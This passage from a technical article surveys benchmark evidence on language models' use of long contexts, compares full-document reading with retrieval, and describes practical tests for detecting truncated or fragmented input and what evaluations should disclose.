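The length of the chain mattered much more. With the input fixed at 200,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 75% for chains of 8 papers to 54% for chains of 32. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed above 80% up to 16 papers but dropped to 59% at 32. On yes-or-no questions with chains of 16 or more, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models answered "no" nearly every time, which is no better than guessing.

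Counting was harder still. Four of the eight models never got a count right. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was right 79% of the time when each group contained 100 connected papers and 25% of the time when it contained 250.

A further experiment suggests why. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 68% on multiple-choice questions that each had a correct option. When the researchers added an incorrect option to each question, that none of the papers was reachable, Luna's score fell to 14% and it wrote about half as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%. Luna seems to have stopped searching as soon as a negative answer was available.

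A model with this tendency could wrongly report that a contract has no penalty clause, even with the whole contract in its window. More reasoning raised Luna's score from 38% to 48% but used about eight times as many output tokens. It did not reliably help the other two models in that experiment.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide with 30 models and inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. The strongest models recalled facts almost perfectly but did much worse at state tracking, where every step changes the answer. In one task, the model reads a description of piles of coins and a long series of additions, removals and swaps, then has to say how many coins each pile contains. On this and two similar tasks, leading models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 often did no better than simple baselines such as guessing.

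These tasks require more steps as the text grows, so they become harder as well as longer. The researchers therefore included tasks that should become easier with more text. In one, the model predicts a chess player's next move from their past games, and more games give it more to learn from. Accuracy sometimes rose at moderate lengths but then declined. This is better evidence than the coin test that long inputs still interfere with how models use information.

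Yen and colleagues told the models not to rely on code. An agent with a programming tool could write a short script that counts the coins correctly every time, provided the text is regular enough to parse. Meeting notes that describe the same changes in ordinary prose would be harder to parse this way.

Results on practical tasks look better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a single test under "Long context", in which an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a working copy. The model passed 87.6% of the checks, in runs that filled up to a million tokens of context. But an agent can run its program, notice an error and reread the documentation, so the score doesn't measure how much it missed on first reading.

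The 2025 findings therefore hold only partly for the leading models of late 2026. The best of them now rarely lose a passage in a long input. Combining many passages still often fails, and the number of passages to combine seems to matter more than the number of tokens around them. Nobody has yet repeated Du and colleagues' padding experiments on these models, so it isn't clear whether length alone still makes them worse at simple problems.

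### Reading the whole document or retrieving passages

When a document fits in the context window, a developer can supply all of it or only the passages that a search selects. In comparisons from 2024 and 2025, supplying the whole document mostly gave better results, by modest margins. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024), Zhuowan Li and colleagues at Google found that the whole text gave better scores on average, but that both methods produced the same answer to more than 60% of questions. *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs* (2025) also found that the whole text generally worked better, especially for questions about Wikipedia articles, although selected passages worked better for questions about conversations.

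*LaRA*, a 2025 benchmark with 2,326 questions and 11 models, found no overall winner between retrieval and reading the whole text. Reading the whole text had a small advantage at 32,000 tokens, and retrieval had one at 128,000. Weaker models gained more from retrieval, perhaps because they have more trouble with long inputs. Retrieval's advantage at 128,000 tokens may well have shrunk since then, because current models find passages much more reliably.

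In Chroma's chat-history test, every model did better with 300 relevant tokens than with 113,000 tokens of chat history. But people had marked the relevant messages in advance, so the test shows what retrieval could achieve with a perfect search, much like the selective cuts in Arjmandi's truncation study. Real searches miss relevant text. When He and colleagues tested Llama on long reports and court cases, it scored lower with retrieved passages than with a document whose middle was missing.

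The type of question is a better guide than the averages:

| Question | Better method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One fact in a collection of thousands of documents | Retrieval | The collection doesn't fit |
| One fact in a single report | Either | Both usually find it |
| Whether a contract contains a certain clause | Whole document | A search can't prove that something is absent |
| How a rule and its exceptions fit together | Whole document | The exception may not resemble the question |
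| A count or average over hundreds of records | A database or script | Retrieval misses records, and models miscount long lists |

Retrieval costs less than reading the whole document for a single question. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At that price, reading a 200,000-token report costs $1.60, while reading 10,000 tokens of retrieved passages costs 8 cents. A hundred questions would cost $160 with the whole report and $8 with retrieval, not counting the answers.

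Caching can reverse this. If the service stores its work on the report, it charges less for later questions. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a 98% discount for cached input, which would cut the cost of each later question to about 3 cents. The hundred questions would then cost about $4.80 with the whole report, less than with retrieval, excluding any storage charge. The savings depend on asking the questions before the cache expires, so retrieval remains far cheaper for a report that someone consults once a month.

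Zhuowan Li and colleagues also proposed a combination in which the model first gets the retrieved passages and either answers or says they are insufficient. If they are insufficient, the software supplies the whole document. This kept accuracy close to that of reading everything and cut the cost by 65% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 39% for GPT-4o. However, it depends on the model recognising that something is missing, which is unlikely if the search returns the contract's payment rule without the exception.

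## How can one tell that part of a document was not read?

Asking the model is unreliable, because it has no record of text that software removed before the model ran. For some Claude models, Anthropic's API automatically adds a running count of the space left in the context window to the prompt. This count covers only text that reached the model, so it doesn't show whether another program shortened the document first.

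### Comparing a shortened copy with the original

Models can overlook a gap even when they have the complete text for comparison. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, then asked for the missing lines. The 4,302 pairs were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. Each pair averaged 5,000 tokens, far less than any of the models' context windows. The table gives the F1 scores for five of the models.

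| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

A short conventional program could solve the task perfectly. Models were much better at finding added lines than missing ones. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code.

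Fu and colleagues suggest that self-attention is the cause, since a deleted line leaves no token for the model to attend to. Marking each gap with the words "missing line" raised the average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run without reasoning, from 66.9 to 83.3, and for GPT-4.1 mini from 35.5 to 52.1. These gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, because a marker also shows where a line was deleted.

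A newer model did much better on two of the three tasks. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) describes a rerun on 3,278 examples in which Claude Sonnet 4 scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences. On code changes, it scored 44.7 with the original prompt and 23.4 with a more general one. The code scores were low because the model listed lines that were not missing. With the original prompt, it found 99.9% of the missing lines but listed about 13 lines per example, when fewer than four were missing.

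### Detecting a cut without the original

A summary or set of notes is harder to check than a shortened copy, because it has different wording and may leave things out on purpose. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether models could find errors in medical notes by comparing them with transcripts of the consultations. Each pair of notes had one correct version and one flawed version. Across eight ways of setting up the check, models gave the flawed note a lower score in 79–94% of pairs when it contained added or altered information, but in only 50–63% when it was missing a fact, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

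The most effective remedy was to list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. One version detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. Another detected 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%.

A model that receives only a truncated document can't compare it with the original, so it must rely on clues in the remaining text to detect that something is missing. A contract might list 12 sections in its table of contents but stop after the ninth, or refer to a schedule that isn't there. A script can check for gaps in numbering, but many documents aren't numbered.

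A list of expected information can help too. In another experiment in *Croissant Tasks*, an agent filled in a form describing a 55-page research paper but missed three settings that appeared close together on page 30. The form had fields for all three, so the gap was visible, and a later run filled them in. But an empty field doesn't show whether the text was missing from the model's input, the model overlooked it, or the document never contained the information.

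### Counting tokens

A developer can check most of this without relying on the model's judgement. The first step is to compare the extracted text with the original file, since a PDF reader may have dropped pages before any tokens were counted. The next is to count the tokens with the model's own tokenizer. The request fits if:

document + instructions + conversation + tool descriptions + reserved output ≤ context window

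Using another model's tokenizer can give the wrong token count, even if that model is an earlier version of the same one, as with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic offers a service that estimates the count before a user sends a request.

After the call, the developer can compare the number of tokens sent with the number the service reports as processed. In *18 posts tagged “long-context”*, Willison (2025) describes sending a code base of about 63,000 tokens to a version of Qwen2.5 with a million-token window and asking for a detailed description. The answer seemed to cover only the last file. The usage report listed 2,048 input tokens, which turned out to be Ollama's default limit at the time. Willison had counted the 63,000 tokens with OpenAI's tokenizer, but a different tokenizer could not explain a thirtyfold gap.

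A series of longer and longer inputs can reveal an unknown limit. For example:

| Tokens sent | Tokens reported |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 4,000 | 2,048 |
| 8,000 | 2,048 |

The reported count stops growing at 2,048, so the software must be cutting anything longer. The OpenAI users mentioned earlier found an apparent limit of about 72,000 tokens in a similar way.

Caching can make a complete request look truncated. Anthropic's usage report has separate figures for new input, text read from the cache and text written to it. If 175,000 tokens of a 180,000-token request come from the cache, the figure for new input is only 5,000. The developer has to add all three figures to get the length of the full input.

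A setting in a configuration file doesn't prove that the software is using it. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) describes a case in which Ollama's desktop application restarted its own server, which had no context limit, and blocked the server with the limit from starting. Requests still succeeded, but the window was too large, rather than too small, and used up the computer's memory. The researchers found the actual window size only in Ollama's list of running models.

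A developer can test an encoder model by changing a sentence on the document's last page and recomputing the embedding. If the embedding is exactly the same, the model probably never received that page.

### Planting test facts

Many chat products don't show token counts. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) warns that researchers who use them may not know when they have exceeded the context window. They can still test a product by adding invented facts to a copy of the document before uploading it, such as "The code for the blue cabinet is 48213", and then asking for each one. The facts should be impossible to guess, and adding them before the upload ensures that they pass through the same software as the rest of the text.

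Suppose that a fraction u of the document goes unread and that n facts are in random places. Each fact has a probability of 1 − u of being in the part that was read. The probability that at least one is in the unread part is therefore:

1 − (1 − u)ⁿ

If 20% goes unread, 14 facts expose it with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁴, or about 96%. Smaller gaps require more facts:

| Share unread | Facts needed for a 95% chance of detection |
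|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Even spacing works better when the missing text is a single block. If ten facts are placed at 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% of the document, any missing block that covers 20% of it must remove at least one fact. The pattern of found and missed facts also shows where the cut is. If the model finds the first five facts and none of the last five, it probably never received the second half.

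The formula assumes that the model finds every fact it receives. If it finds each one 98% of the time, it has a 25% chance of missing at least one of 14 even when nothing has been cut. Repeating the test helps to distinguish a cut from the model's mistakes, because a cut at a fixed position removes the same facts every time, while the mistakes are more likely to vary.

Passing the test shows only that the model had access to those places. A model can copy a code from page 30 and still fail to connect a payment rule on page 5 with an exception on page 28. In a retrieval system, even access is uncertain, because the search may fetch the segment about the blue cabinet when the question mentions it but not when someone asks a real question.

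### Testing for lost connections

Planted facts and token counts don't detect context fragmentation, because the model can receive every token even when splitting separates related passages. One way to check for fragmentation is to move the segment boundaries and ask the same questions again. With 512-token segments, for example, the boundaries could be shifted by 256 tokens.

If two pieces of evidence are d tokens apart, and d is at most half the segment length L, the original and shifted boundaries can't both separate them. The chance that one of them does is 2d/L. With 512-token segments, half of all pairs 128 tokens apart would be together in one run and separated in the other. If the answer changes between runs, the boundary may be responsible. Generative models can give different answers to identical input, though, so the developer should first repeat the run with the boundaries unchanged.

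An answer that stays the same is weaker evidence, because if the pieces are more than 512 tokens apart, both runs separate them and can give the same wrong answer.

Another test is to record where the evidence for each question is and score the questions in groups:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Accuracy drops sharply after a fixed position | Truncation at the end |
| Accuracy drops when the evidence is spread over more than one segment | Splitting |
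| Accuracy is low in the middle, but token counts are complete | The model's use of long inputs |

Khan and T's results for Laya, described earlier, fit the first pattern.

Standard benchmarks often can't show whether part of a document was not read. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 long-context benchmarks and found none that controlled the position of a reasoning task, the surrounding text and the total length together. Its own test placed a school mathematics problem either at the end of the input or in the middle of other problems with worked solutions. At about 64,000 tokens, moving the problem to the middle lowered MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy from 96% to 8%. The accuracy of its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, fell from 100% to 68%, while DeepSeek-V3.2's stayed at 98%. Each figure comes from 50 problems.

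Software that removes the middle of a prompt could produce a similar drop, and ruling this out requires token counts. When the problem was in the middle, 76% of wrong answers from the first five models tested matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end. The models seem to have often confused the problem with its neighbours.

*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups questions by whether the answer depends on one part of the document or on evidence from all over it. Models scored 7.3 to 10.8 points lower on the second group. The two groups contain different tasks, so the distance between pieces of evidence may not explain the whole gap.

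The most direct test of splitting is to process a sample of documents both whole and in segments with the same model. The sample should include the longest documents that fit in the context window, because they have the most boundaries between segments. A person needs to check any disagreement, because the answer from the whole document can also be wrong. If 60 randomly chosen documents produce no disagreements, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 5%.

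### How hidden cuts distort benchmarks

The German public-sector benchmark *MÖVE*, published in June 2026, states its truncation policy in detail. It cuts only the ends of documents, never the instructions, and reserves between 512 and 8,192 tokens for the answer, depending on the model. A model with a 2,048-token window therefore has at most 1,536 tokens for its input. It would receive less than 8% of a 20,000-token report, while a model with a 128,000-token window would receive all of it.

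The researchers chose not to split long documents, even though this penalized models with short windows, because they wanted to test the models rather than the software around them. The scores are therefore most useful to an office that plans to run a model without such software.

Chen and colleagues also say that they remove the middle of documents that don't fit. Their documents range from about 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, but many of the 46 models they tested have 128,000-token windows. With 8,000 tokens reserved for output, such a model receives less than half of a 256,000-token document. Missing evidence may explain part of its lower score on the longest documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a million-token window and needed no cuts, scored 74.5 on the shortest documents and 71.8 on the longest.

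The limit can affect scores in unexpected ways. *IntentTwin* (2026) tested how well one trained model predicted a user's exact next action on the same 992 examples with five prompt limits.

| Prompt limit in tokens | Exact predictions |
|---|---|
| 256 | 38.0% |
| 384 | 37.4% |
| 768 | 43.4% |
| 1,024 | 9.7% |
| 2,048 | 74.5% |

Someone who saw only the result at 1,024 tokens would badly underestimate this model. The scores also don't rise steadily with the limit, so one can't estimate the score at one length from the score at another.

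Output limits can cause similar distortions. *Croissant Tasks* describes two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on a code-reasoning test. With a limit of 2,048 output tokens, 15 of 489 responses were invalid and F1 was 80.2. With the service's default limit, none were invalid and F1 was 94.6. The model's hidden reasoning probably sometimes used up the 2,048 tokens before the model could write an answer.

Leaving out truncated runs can also mislead, because Brueckner and colleagues found that doing so would raise the scores of the weakest systems in their agent test.

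### What an evaluation should disclose

Readers can judge these effects only if an evaluation reports:

- the exact model and tokenizer, and the context window set in the software as well as the model's maximum
- the number of tokens reserved for output, including hidden reasoning
- which part of an overlong input the software removes, and whether it protects the instructions
- how many inputs each model received incomplete, and how much text they lost
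- the scores on complete inputs alone, alongside the overall scores
- the segment length, overlap and merging method, if the software splits documents
- how the scoring treats errors, unfinished answers and runs that hit the limit

An agent can use more tokens over a whole task than the context window holds without any text being cut. In *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), an agent used an average of 1.7 million tokens per task on a set of 150 programming tasks, which is more than the window holds, but that total counts the same history again each time the agent resubmitted it. None of the 8,076 model calls reached the context limit, and the longest prompt filled only about 13% of the window.

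Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, lists the output limits for 12 models. Eleven had limits between 200 and 2,048 tokens, and one had no explicit limit. Pall also reports the main result separately for the questions on which no text was truncated, so readers can check whether truncation affected it.
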